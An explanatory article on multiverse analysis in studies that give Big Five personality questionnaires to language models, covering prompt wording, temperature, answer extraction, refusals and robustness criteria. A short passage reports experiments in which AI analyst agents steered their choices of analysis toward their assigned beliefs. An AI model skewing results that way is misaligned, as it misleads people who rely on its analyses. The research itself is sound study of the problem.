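# Multiverse analysis and robustness checks in studies of language model personality

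## How a language model gets a trait score

Multiverse analysis checks how much a research result depends on the choices researchers made in obtaining it. They run the study under every set of choices that a competent researcher could defend, or under a planned sample of them, and look at all the results together. Psychologists and statisticians developed the method for studies of people. Researchers have recently begun to give personality questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to report that one model is more agreeable or more anxious than another. These studies are cheap to run and involve many small decisions. Following one question from the questionnaire to the published number shows where those decisions are made.

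### One item in a questionnaire

Most of these studies measure the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe differences in personality. The traits are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (many questionnaires score its opposite, neuroticism) and openness (some questionnaires label it intellect or imagination). A typical inventory from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of questionnaire material, has 50 short statements, called items, with ten for each trait. Item 14, for example, is "Worry about things", and the respondent marks how well it fits on a five-point scale from 1, "Very Inaccurate", to 5, "Very Accurate".

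There is no official way to administer these items. IPIP lets users change the order, instructions, wording and number of response options, and says that small variations of this kind have little effect on results. That claim is based on experience with human respondents. Whether it also holds for language models is an empirical question, but in much of the research on model personality, researchers have used the same freedom without checking.

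### From the prompt to an answer

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) comes next. The researcher therefore has to turn item 14 into a text that an answer would continue. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) built each prompt from a preamble that introduces the task, then the item, then a postamble that lists the permitted answers. The instructions for people need some rewriting, since IPIP's sample form asks respondents to compare themselves with others of their own sex and roughly their own age.

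Many models also accept a system prompt, a separate block of text that comes before the conversation and sets the model's role or rules. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, tested nine models on seven instruments, including the 50-item IPIP inventory. They put the general rules of the test in the system prompt and the item with its options in the user's message, and they sent each item as a separate request so that no earlier answer could affect a later one. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) instead describes batches of ten items in random order. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 questionnaires to 22 models and put each whole questionnaire into a single prompt. With a single prompt, the answer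 to item 14 comes after thirteen other answers in the same text, and any pattern in them can carry over.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the answer "1", 0.6 to "2" and 0.1 to "3". A chatbot turns these probabilities into text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the probability of "2" rises to 0.78, and as T approaches 0 it approaches 1, so the output is "2" almost every time.

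Studies differ in how they extract the model's answer. Shao and colleagues let the model generate up to 32 tokens of text and looked for a valid option in it. Serapio-García and colleagues ranked the options by their probabilities instead of generating text. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, kept the whole probability distribution over the five options. In the example, the most probable answer is 2, while the mean of the distribution is 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.8, so the extraction method alone can change the item's score by 0.2 points. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that instead computes the trait score from the model's internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text.

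Researchers no longer have all of these options with some commercial models. Anthropic's *migration guide* states that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that sets a non-default temperature. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that the available settings vary by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message indicating that reasoning models do not supply token probabilities. Default settings can also differ, which is easier to miss. According to Anthropic, a request that leaves the "thinking" setting blank runs without intermediate reasoning on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Claude Opus 5, so sending that same request to both models tests them under different procedures.

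### From ten answers to one score

Item 14, "Worry about things", is reverse-keyed because agreeing with it counts against emotional stability. Under the IPIP scoring rule, "Very Inaccurate" scores 5 on such an item and "Very Accurate" scores 1, so an answer x becomes 6 − x. Eight of the ten emotional stability items are reverse-keyed. If a model answers 4 on the two forward-keyed items, 2 on item 14 and three other reverse-keyed items, and 1 on the remaining four, the scores after reversal are six 4s and four 5s, which add up to 44. IPIP uses this sum as the trait score, but studies of language models often use the mean, which is 4.4 here.

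Now suppose that on the last four items the model returns a statement that an AI system has no moods. Shao and colleagues average the remaining valid answers, which would give 4.0. Scoring the four refusals as the midpoint, 3, would give 3.6. A researcher could also resend the request, as Shao and colleagues did, with up to five attempts per item. Even so, about 27% of the emotional stability items in their study ended without a usable answer, so the rule for missing answers can affect the score for this trait a good deal.

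The table lists the decisions met so far, with a modest number of options at each.

| Decision | Options | Number | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item wording | original, two paraphrases | 3 | 3 |
| Grouping | single items, batches of ten, whole inventory | 3 | 9 |
| Instruction | three wordings | 3 | 27 |
| Option labels | numerals, letters | 2 | 54 |
| Option order | "inaccurate" first, "accurate" first | 2 | 108 |
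| System prompt | none, a short neutral one | 2 | 216 |
| Extraction method | generated text, token probabilities | 2 | 432 |
| Temperature | 0, default | 2 | 864 |
| Unusable answers | skip, retry, score as midpoint | 3 | 2,592 |

Some of these 2,592 combinations are duplicates, because temperature and the handling of refusals make no difference when a researcher reads token probabilities instead of sampling answers. Removing the duplicates leaves 1,512. Each row of the table looks reasonable on its own, and the table omits the language of the test, the choice of inventory and the reasoning setting.

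Published designs reach similar numbers. Schwager and colleagues wrote five versions of each of four prompt components, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 prompts with the same intended meaning for one item and one persona. Serapio-García and colleagues combined 50 short self-descriptions, five instructions and five postambles into 1,250 prompt profiles and ran 419 items under each, for 523,750 responses per model. The self-descriptions change the character the model is asked to portray, so only the 25 combinations of instruction and postamble are purely changes of procedure. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a smaller grid of three system prompts, three temperatures and three repeated runs, or 27 outputs per item.

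### One difference out of many

A specification is one complete set of such choices. For two models A and B, the quantity that a comparison reports is the difference between their trait scores under one specification s:

d(s) = score of A under s − score of B under s

If A scores 4.4 on emotional stability and B scores 4.1, the difference d is 0.3. A new instruction that raises both scores by 0.2 does not change d, but one that raises only B's score, by 0.5, makes d equal to −0.2 and reverses the ranking. A paper's claim that A is more emotionally stable than B usually rests on a single value of d, out of the hundreds or thousands that the same researchers could have obtained with equal justification. That value is not a random sample from the possible values, because the researchers chose the specification that produced it.

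Results can differ greatly between specifications, as an example from outside personality shows. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, the pull that a number mentioned earlier exerts on a later estimate, under 2,430 specifications, and found effects ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Some of that spread is legitimate, because Vaccaro varied the model family and the content of the questions as well as the system prompt and the handling of outliers. But a researcher who reported only one well-chosen specification could have claimed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring.

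### Choices made after seeing the data

Psychologists encountered this problem with human participants long before researchers gave questionnaires to language models. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions that researchers leave open while they collect and analyse data, such as when to stop, which observations to drop and which measure to report. They simulated 15,000 experiments in which no effect existed and counted how often at least one analysis was statistically significant at the 5% level. Choosing between two outcome measures and their average raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%, and combining four such freedoms raised it to 60.7%. To demonstrate the problem, they also ran a real experiment with 20 students and used the same freedoms to obtain a significant result that listening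 to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that choices of analysis can produce misleading significant results even when nobody cheats. Write y for the data, φ for the choices of analysis and T for the resulting test. A researcher who fixes φ in advance computes T(y; φ), while one who goes fishing computes many tests and reports the best. Gelman and Loken were concerned with a researcher who runs only one test but makes choices that depend on the data, so that the test is really T(y; φ(y)). With different data, the same researcher would have made other, equally sensible choices and might still have found a significant result. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its problems concern health care or the military. A pattern found only among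 men or only among women would fit the theory, and either could be readily explained.

The same thing can happen with item 14. A researcher expects model A to be more stable, runs the inventory and notices that model B has refused four items about moods. Dropping these items for both models seems fair and gives d = 0.3. If A had refused them instead, scoring refusals as the midpoint might have seemed just as fair. The researcher ran only one analysis and didn't try others to get a preferred result.

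Real cases are often milder. Fedorinina and colleagues tried several prompts before their main experiment and kept the one with the fewest refusals and the most usable answers. They disclosed this and did not look at the trait scores when choosing, so nobody steered the result towards a particular profile. Still, the choice depended on data, and a prompt that reduces refusals may also change the answers. A trial run also gives less protection than it would with people, because a psychologist can try out a questionnaire on one group and then recruit another, whereas a trial on a language model usually uses the same model as the main study.

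The lesson from human studies needs one adjustment for language models. The simulations by Simmons and colleagues concern chance variation in small samples, and Gelman and Loken note that multiple comparisons matter less when differences are large and measurement is precise. With a language model, a researcher can easily run the same prompt a thousand times, until the error bar on d almost vanishes and nearly any difference is statistically significant. The extra runs don't reduce the difference between d under this specification and d under the next one. So false results in this field probably come less often from sampling chance than from differences that are real under one procedure and disappear under others.

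### Repeatability, robustness and validity

Papers on model personality often call a result "stable" or "reliable", but these words can mean different things. One meaning is repeatability, which is getting the same result when the same procedure is run again. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) describes a test of only this, in which each model completed seven questionnaires 100 times with the same prompt and random seed. The seed is the number that starts the random draws. Fixing it almost guarantees identical output on systems that support it, so high agreement in such a test is weak evidence of anything beyond repeatability.

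Multiverse analysis is mainly concerned with robustness, which is agreement between different procedures. Fedorinina and colleagues tested this in a limited way by running each questionnaire three times at each of four temperature settings. Scores on two personality inventories were very stable, but every run used the same prompt. Shao and colleagues tested repetition and change of procedure separately. Using data from five repeated runs, a classifier could identify which of nine models had produced a set of item answers about 81 to 83% of the time, against 11% by guessing. They then ran a second prompt with the same intended meaning, and scores moved little for the two GPT models and more for several others. The two prompts ran about two months apart, and the companies may have updated the models in between, which could also explain the changes in scores.

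A score is valid if it measures the trait it is meant to measure. Serapio-García and colleagues checked this in part by correlating scores on a 300-item inventory with scores on a different, 44-item one across their 1,250 prompt profiles. The average correlation between matching traits was 0.90 for Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model trained to follow instructions, and about zero for Llama 2 70B, a Meta model without that training. Both questionnaires rely on self-description, however, and *The Personality Illusion* reports a dissociation between how models describe themselves and how they behave. A score can also be repeatable and robust to rewording without being valid. A model that answered "4" to every item would get the same score every time, however the items were worded. On the IPIP inventory, where five extraversion items are forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed, its extraversion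 score would always be exactly 3.0.

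## Which changes of procedure leave the question the same

Changing an item's wording can change the question, although every option in the table that produced the 1,512 specifications counted earlier looked harmless. If a researcher replaced "Worry about things" with "Panic about things" and model B's score moved, the move would not be evidence about the robustness of the original result, because B would have answered a different question. The researcher therefore needs a rule for which options belong in a robustness check, and has to fix it before running the models.

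### Defining a reasonable specification

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2019), in *Specification Curve*, admitted only specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and non-redundant. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, objected that published analyses rarely explained why their options counted as arbitrary, and described three ways options can fail to be interchangeable. Options can differ in how well they measure the trait or other attribute under study, in precision, and in which effect they estimate. For example, one analysis may estimate a drug's total effect on blood pressure, while another estimates only the part that does not come from weight loss.

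For a comparison of two models, these ideas give "reasonable" an exact meaning. The researcher first states the target: which system, which trait and which conditions of use. A set of specifications is then reasonable if, given what the researcher knows before collecting data,

- every specification would give the same difference d if it measured perfectly,
- no specification has a known advantage in validity over another,
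- all of them estimate d with similar precision, and
- no two of them are bound to give the same result.

These four conditions concern what a researcher should expect, but two specifications that meet all of them may still yield values of d with opposite signs. If the specifications differ only in the prompt, the gap between their values is a prompt artifact, meaning a change in answers caused by a prompt change that should not alter the question.

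### How a long list can bury a difference

Del Giudice and Gangestad sort decisions into three types. A decision is equivalent (Type E) when evidence or theory suggests that the options will perform alike. All of these options belong in one multiverse, the set of results from all the reasonable specifications. A decision is non-equivalent (Type N) when one option is better for the purpose, or when the options address different questions. The researcher should drop the inferior options or analyse them separately. A decision is uncertain (Type U) when there is no compelling reason to expect the options to be equivalent or non-equivalent, or when a researcher suspects a difference but doesn't know which option is better. For uncertain decisions, they recommend separate, openly exploratory analyses.

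Sorting the options matters because each added decision multiplies the number of specifications. Suppose there are five decisions with two options each, and one option is better in every case. Only one of the 32 specifications, about 3%, makes the better choice every time. With three options per decision, the share falls to one in 243, or 0.4%. An average over all the specifications would mostly reflect procedures that researchers should not have used.

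Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated this with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation had a direct effect of 0.20 on depression. They first crossed 19 ways of measuring inflammation with 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers, without asking whether the options were equivalent. The 1,216 estimates had a median of 0.01, and only 27% were statistically significant. They then sorted the decisions by whether the options were equivalent. This left two sets of six specifications, because it was uncertain whether fatigue is a consequence of both inflammation and depression or a step between them. The estimates lay between 0.14 and 0.16 in the set with the correct assumption, a little low because the measures were imperfect, and between −0.04 and 0.01 in the other. A researcher could not have told which set was correct from how well the two causal models fit the data.

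A trait study can go wrong in the same way. Suppose model A scores 0.3 higher than model B on extraversion, whether there is no system prompt or a neutral one. With a third prompt, which tells the model to play a cheerful tour guide, both score 4.9, so one in three specifications shows no difference. If the study also uses three answer formats, and one is too coarse to detect a gap of 0.3, five of the nine specifications show no difference and the median difference is zero.

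Sorting gives researchers a new freedom, since they could call any inconvenient option inferior. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that researchers must justify each classification openly, with evidence or theory, so that readers can dispute it. This makes abuse easier to spot but can't prevent it.

### Sorting the choices in a trait study

The table applies the three types to a study that compares two models in ordinary use. Several classifications depend on the study's focus on ordinary use.

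| Choice | What it can change besides surface form | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Item paraphrase | how strong, frequent or clinical the statement sounds | equivalent after a check, otherwise uncertain |
| Item order | which earlier answers the model can see | equivalent in a shared prompt, redundant with separate requests |
| Option symbols | associations, such as letters with school grades | equivalent |
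| Option order | which number means agreement, if numbers and words come apart | equivalent if they stay together |
| Answer format | whether the model rates itself, picks an action or writes freely | uncertain |
| System prompt | who is answering | neutral wordings equivalent, roles not |
| Temperature | which feature of the answer distribution the score reflects | not equivalent |
| Extraction method | whether refusals and prior reasoning count | uncertain |
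| Language | cultural references, and the training data the model draws on | uncertain |
| Treatment of refusals | which items enter the score | midpoint inferior, skipping or retrying uncertain |

Even paraphrases, which look like the safest change, need checking, as item 14 shows. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for testing model personality within a conversation, rewords "Worry about things" as "Have anxiety about situations" and "Stress over issues", with a manual check that the meaning stayed the same. All three concern the same tendency, but "anxiety" is also the name of a clinical condition, and a model that has learned to deny having feelings might deny anxiety more readily than worry. Other rewordings replace the content. In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) adapted human items to language models, turning "Is depressed,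 blue" into "Focuses on negative aspects". They warn that such items cannot match the construct validity of the originals. An adapted questionnaire is a different instrument and needs its own multiverse analysis.

Item order matters only when the model can see its earlier answers. If each item has its own request, shuffling the items only adds duplicates to the multiverse.

A researcher can reverse the response options in two ways. One is to list "5, Very Accurate" first and keep every number with its words. The other is to relabel the scale so that 1 means "Very Accurate", which breaks the convention that higher numbers mean more. If a model answers by that convention instead of the new labels, its trait score changes for a reason unrelated to the trait.

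Changing the answer format can change the task. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) points out that a rating scale adds a step, because the respondent must translate a reaction to a situation into a position on the scale. Its test instead uses multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. That may be an improvement, but choosing an action and rating oneself may not be equally valid measures, and nobody has settled which is better for language models.

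The extraction method can leave out part of a model's behavior. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 to words that begin a refusal and 0.3 to the five options together, its generated text will usually contain a refusal. A researcher who reads the option probabilities and rescales them to add up to one still gets a score, but it is based only on the minority of cases in which the model would have answered. For a model that normally reasons before it answers, probabilities taken without that reasoning describe a process that users may never encounter.

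Refusals also affect whether two scores rest on the same items. If A's emotional stability score uses ten items and B's uses six, part of d reflects the four items that B skipped. Dropping those items for both models fixes this but lowers reliability, the share of variation in a score that is signal rather than noise. By the standard formula for test length, cutting a scale from ten items to six of similar quality lowers a reliability of 0.80 to about 0.71. Scoring refusals as the midpoint is harder to defend, because a refusal to claim moods does not mean that the statement is half true of the model.

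Changing the language of the prompts may change the question. Lin (2025) warns in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a study of cultural differences confounds culture with language if it prompts in Chinese for one culture and in English for the other. A comparison of two models can avoid this by testing both models in both languages, and Shao and colleagues ran their whole battery in each. But if model A is more agreeable than model B in English and not in Chinese, both findings may be correct. The target should therefore name the languages it covers, and each language should have its own multiverse.

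### Who is answering

A system prompt belongs in the multiverse only if it adds no information about the respondent. *Stable Personas* (2026), which concerns attention-deficit symptoms and not the Big Five, reports scores for models told to play people with low, moderate or high levels of those symptoms. Across three prompt designs, mean self-reported scores ran from 0.9 to 1.8 for the low role, from 15.1 to 21.1 for the moderate role, and from 28.2 to 30.1 for the high role. The three roles describe different respondents, so only a change of design within a role is a change of procedure, though for the moderate role it still moved the mean score by up to six points.

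The same sentence can therefore be what one study measures and a source of error in another. Schwager and colleagues wanted to know how well models portray assigned characters, so they measured the character and treated its wording as a source of artifacts. A comparison of default models should not assign a character at all. "You are a helpful assistant", the kind of baseline Tosato and colleagues used, is a borderline case. It is close to what developers train these models to be and probably has little effect on openness, but an instruction to be helpful is directly relevant to agreeableness, so a researcher measuring that trait should treat the prompt as an uncertain case.

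Nearly empty instructions also cause problems. According to Lin, a model given too little guidance may respond to features the researcher never intended, while a prompt that specifies too much may measure instruction-following instead of a disposition. Shao and colleagues lean towards more guidance, with a standard prompt that fixes the model's identity and stance and gives a rule for mapping the items onto an AI system. Their scores describe models under that rule, so a claim about the models in general would require a multiverse that also includes other defensible rules.

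Studies also differ in whether they target the default assistant or the model in all its uses. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring AI personality, covers only default personalities, on the grounds that many users probably keep the default even where a service lets them change it. *PTCBENCH* (2026) measures a "native" personality under neutral conditions and then studies how locations and events change it. Both choices are defensible, but a model's default score is of little use to a company that builds a customer-service product on that model.

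Let d_c be the difference between the models in context c, and w_c the share of use that takes place in it. A claim about all uses concerns the weighted sum

D = Σ w_c · d_c

If d is 0.5 for the default assistant, which accounts for 20% of use, and 0.1 under the system prompts that businesses write, which account for the rest, then D is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. The default difference and D measure different things, so a gap between 0.5 and 0.18 does not indicate poor robustness. Estimating D requires a sample of real contexts with realistic weights, which three role prompts made up by a researcher do not provide. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which studies other uses of language models, treats three families of prompts as draws from a wider universe of common strategies. It uses generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that estimates how far scores extend beyond the conditions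 tested. The same reasoning applies to neutral instructions in a trait study, provided the researcher says which universe they represent.

### Temperature zero

Researchers often set the temperature to zero to remove noise, but this also changes what a score estimates, from the mean of the model's answers to its most probable answer. Tosato and colleagues used temperature zero in most of their experiments to isolate the effects of the changes they made.

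Scores at temperature zero and mean scores at temperature 1 can give different estimates of the difference between two models. Suppose that on one item A answers "4" with probability 0.6 and "5" with probability 0.4, while B answers "4" with probability 0.6 and "3" with probability 0.4. At temperature zero both score 4, so d is 0. At temperature 1 their means are 4.4 and 3.6, so d is 0.8. If instead A answers "4" with probability 0.51 and "3" with probability 0.49, and B has the reverse probabilities, they differ by a full point at temperature zero, but their means at temperature 1 differ by only 0.02. Averaging over ten items makes such jumps smaller, but it does not make the two quantities the same.

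Lin adds that the setting with the highest reliability may be the least representative of ordinary use. Lowering the temperature does improve repeatability. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had models grade texts with a fixed prompt. Agreement between runs was 0.89 near temperature zero and 0.39 at 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That result is not about personality, and a researcher can reduce the same noise in a trait score by averaging many runs. Some models also work badly at temperature zero, so Tosato and colleagues used 0.6 in their comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models. For claims about what users encounter, many runs at the default temperature are the better choice, and temperature zero belongs in a separate analysis.

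### Behaviour in a task

A researcher could ask a model whether it worries, or give it a risky task and count its warnings. Del Giudice and Gangestad use a very similar choice, between a questionnaire and a behavioural observation, as an example of an uncertain decision. The two measures are unlikely to be equally valid, but there may be no evidence showing which is better.

*Stable Personas* shows how much results can depend on whether a study uses self-reports or observer ratings. Models without an assigned role had a mean self-reported symptom score of 14.7, close to the 15.1 of one version of the moderate role, but observer ratings were 2.2 without a role and 13.4 for that version. Pooling both measures in one multiverse would give an average that describes neither. Behavioural measures should have their own multiverse, and agreement between its results and those from self-reports is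 then evidence about validity.

Two questionnaires may not be interchangeable. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave self-report and behavioural instruments to 56 models and found that a model's apparent profile shifts with the items used. They warn that a researcher could manufacture a profile by selecting items. Picking subsets of a validated scale is therefore a poor way to enlarge a multiverse.

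### Checking equivalence without using the models' answers

Most checks of paraphrases have involved factual questions or grading instructions, but they show what a check on personality items could look like. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes a second model that filters rewritten instructions, because rewriting sometimes shifts the meaning slightly. The filter in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) checks whether two questions have the same intent, assumptions and sentiment, and whether people could use them interchangeably. A reworded personality item also has to be as easy to agree with as the original. "Worry about things" and "Am always worrying about things" share a topic and a sentiment, but fewer respondents would fully agree with the second, and that difference would show up on a five-point scale.

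Human raters can test whether an automatic filter keeps only paraphrases that ask the same question. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators judged whether 1,072 pairs of benchmark questions "ask the exact same thing", and agreed with the filter in 96.9% to 98.0% of cases. The pairs came from formulations the filter had kept, so the result shows that it let few bad paraphrases through, but not how many good ones it rejected. The rejected ones matter if they would have changed the models' answers.

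Subasic and colleagues reworded grading instructions, and raters scored the new versions at 76 out of 100 on whether they asked for the same task. The researchers then had people grade under the different wordings, which shows how much rewording changes the answers of respondents who understand the instructions. They also cite an earlier experiment in which agreement between annotators fell from 0.81 to 0.72 after a rewording, although the annotators had confirmed that the task was the same. The models' consistency fell much further. A trait study could also give its original and reworded items to people. If people answer both versions alike and the models do not, a change in the items' meaning becomes a less likely explanation.

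Validated sets of paraphrases and translations save much of this work. Tosato and colleagues had a model write 100 paraphrases of each item, which two of the researchers checked and improved. For translations, researchers commonly use back-translation. A second translator, who has not seen the original, translates the item back into the first language so that the two versions can be compared. This catches lost or added content better than changes in how strongly the item is worded. No check will establish exact equivalence. Schwager and colleagues argue that exact equivalence would defeat the purpose, since wordings a model cannot distinguish would produce no differences to study.

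Using a model's answers to decide whether paraphrases ask the same question makes a robustness check circular. Suppose three of five paraphrases of item 14 receive a "2" and two receive a "4". A researcher who concludes that the last two must mean something else, and drops them, will report perfect robustness, even though the same data could have revealed a serious prompt artifact. A large shift in answers is weak evidence that the question changed. Lin recounts a study of moral dilemmas in which replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences, even though the labels had no moral content.

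Del Giudice and Gangestad allow some validity checks after data collection, as long as the checks do not involve the outcome. In their example, a researcher may drop a blood marker that barely correlates with the other markers, because dropping it cannot systematically inflate the link between the markers and depression. This rule only partly carries over to robustness studies, where the outcome includes the spread of answers across wordings. Dropping a paraphrase because it correlates poorly with the others in the models under comparison reduces that spread by construction. Using evidence from human respondents to decide which paraphrases to drop avoids this problem. Evidence from models outside the comparison helps less, since they may share training data and quirks with the models being compared.

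### Who should draw up the list

The researchers who run a study know the instrument best, but they also hope for a particular result. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) describe defining "reasonable" without after-the-fact rationalisation as a persistent problem for the whole method. One remedy is to collect options from outside researchers. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) sets out a procedure for doing this and illustrates it with an international study of word recognition.

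AI analysts are cheaper than human ones, but they have biases of their own. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data and question but opposing beliefs, for instance about whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. The odds of measuring immigration by new arrivals, which favoured positive conclusions, were 2.2 times as high for agents with pro-immigration beliefs as for those with anti-immigration beliefs. No agent was told to reach a particular result, and 86% of the reports passed an independent AI review for major errors. Bertran and colleagues found a smaller effect of belief alone. An agent's expectations shifted its conclusions modestly, and prompts that encouraged it to look for support shifted them much more.

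These experiments concern the analysis of existing datasets, and none had agents choose prompts for a personality test. But in the first round of the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposing beliefs produced nearly identical estimates, and the gap grew as they saw results and decided what to try next. This suggests that whoever lists the options for a personality test should do so before seeing any trait scores.

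Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, built this separation into their method. One agent lists the possible choices in a published analysis, and another rates their validity before any estimate exists. In three of the ten papers they examined, the second agent rated the paper's own main choice as invalid, though the agent may have been wrong. Gao and Xiao also found that 150 AI analysts explored a narrower range of choices than human teams had, so agents can add to a list made by people but should not replace it.

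In studies that use personality questionnaires, the model that writes the paraphrases may also be one of the models tested. Tosato and colleagues, for example, generated their paraphrases with Qwen3 235B, which was also one of their subjects. It is an open question whether a model answers its own phrasing more consistently than another model's. A study comparing models A and B can avoid this problem by taking paraphrases from human writers or from a third model.

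## How far each choice moves trait scores

Since 2023, researchers have varied most of these choices one at a time. They report shifts in trait scores from a few hundredths of a point to more than two points on a five-point scale. Some of this range comes from real differences between models, and the rest from how each study varied its prompts and what it counted as a reliable score.

### Two opposite verdicts from 2023

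In 2023, two groups tested the reliability of personality questionnaires on chatbots and reached opposite conclusions. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so their numbers are out of date, but the reasons for the disagreement still matter.

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave a 300-item IPIP inventory to ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2. They used three prompts from earlier studies, one with lettered options, one with numbered options, and one that only asked for a number from 1 to 5. They also reversed the scale in each prompt. If the prompts are equivalent, the 60 item scores behind a trait should not differ significantly between them. They ran 30 tests of this per model, 15 between prompts and 15 between a prompt and its reversed version. ChatGPT's scores differed significantly in 29 tests,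 and the Llama 2 models' scores in 19 to 26. The shifts were also large. ChatGPT scored 4.57 on extraversion with lettered options, 3.22 with numbered options and 2.47 when asked for a number.

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, used the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and crossed five choices, which gave 2,500 settings per model. They counted a questionnaire as reliable if a model's scores varied less across settings than human scores vary across individuals. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the standard deviation across settings was between 0.38 and 0.44, depending on the trait, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people, so they concluded that the questionnaire was reliable. The table gives the largest shift they found for each choice, measured as the difference between the mean under one option and the mean under all the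 others.

| Choice | Options | Largest shift in any trait score |
|---|---|---|
| Item wording | 5 | 0.29 |
| Direction of the scale | 2 | 0.16 |
| Instruction | 5 | 0.14 |
| Language | 10 | 0.14 |
| Option labels | 5 | 0.14 |

When a choice has several options, this comparison understates the gap between the two most different ones. On extraversion, one item wording gave scores 0.26 above the rest and another gave scores 0.29 below the rest, so those two were about 0.44 apart.

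The two studies disagree mostly because of their criteria, since each study's data would lead to the opposite conclusion under the other's criterion. Gupta and colleagues report six scores per trait for ChatGPT, with standard deviations from 0.45 to 0.71. These are below the human figure for every trait, so ChatGPT would have passed. In the data from Huang and colleagues, reversing the scale made a significant difference to all five trait scores, including a shift of only 0.04 on extraversion, so GPT-3.5-Turbo would have failed.

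ChatGPT's scores also varied more in the study by Gupta and colleagues, and the criteria don't explain this. The scores may have varied more because each of Gupta's prompts differed from the others in several ways at once, including labels, option wording and item position. Huang's group used the same three templates but varied labels and scale direction separately. This explanation seems likelier than the one Huang and colleagues suggest, which is that Gupta's group kept the most frequent of five or ten answers instead of averaging. Gupta's group mention that procedure only as an alternative that would give the same result, and both groups ran their models at or near temperature zero.

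Neither criterion suits a comparison of models. With enough items, a significance test will detect differences too small to matter. The human benchmark allows too much variation, because chatbots trained for similar purposes probably differ from one another far less than people do. Huang and colleagues also describe GPT-4-Turbo as stable, although its standard deviations of 0.87 for openness, 0.80 for conscientiousness and 0.81 for agreeableness all exceed the human figure of 0.7.

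### The direction of the scale

Some of the largest shifts in both studies involve scales on which a higher number means less agreement. Gupta's two numerical prompts used 1 for agreement and 5 for disagreement, and ChatGPT's trait scores differed by 0.40 to 0.77 points between them. When both scales were reversed so that 5 meant agreement, the differences fell to between 0.08 and 0.20 points. The gap also narrowed for the two larger Llama 2 models but grew for the smallest.

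When the prompt simply asked for a number, ChatGPT's scores under the two directions of the scale added up to roughly 6 for every trait. That would happen if ChatGPT returned the same digits whichever meaning the prompt gave them, since reversing the scale turns an answer x into 6 − x. It would also happen if the reversed answers were not recoded, so the pattern is not conclusive. Huang and colleagues similarly found that about 3% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's results lay far from the rest, and they link nearly all of these to numeral labels, a descending scale, and the Arabic and Chinese versions.

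The problem seems to persist in some newer models, though this evidence comes from research on opinions and attitudes, not personality. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that, for models trained on different mixtures of opinion texts, reversing the option wordings while keeping the numbers in place usually reversed the apparent effect of the training. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, reports a much smaller effect. Presenting the options in reverse order raised the average score by 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to 0.06 on a five-point scale.

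The average change across models can be small because some models' scores rise and others fall. Shao and colleagues usefully report both the absolute change between their two prompts, which shows how far scores moved, and the signed change, which shows whether they moved in a consistent direction. Reversing the scale is among the checks most worth running because it adds only one option to a study, needs no new wording, and has caused some of the largest known shifts.

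### High consistency between items

Serapio-García and colleagues, whose 2023 paper appeared in a journal in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, found good reliability in some models under specific prompting configurations. They tested 18 models, most of them now history. Reliability here meant internal consistency, the extent to which the items for a trait rise and fall together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items,

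α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

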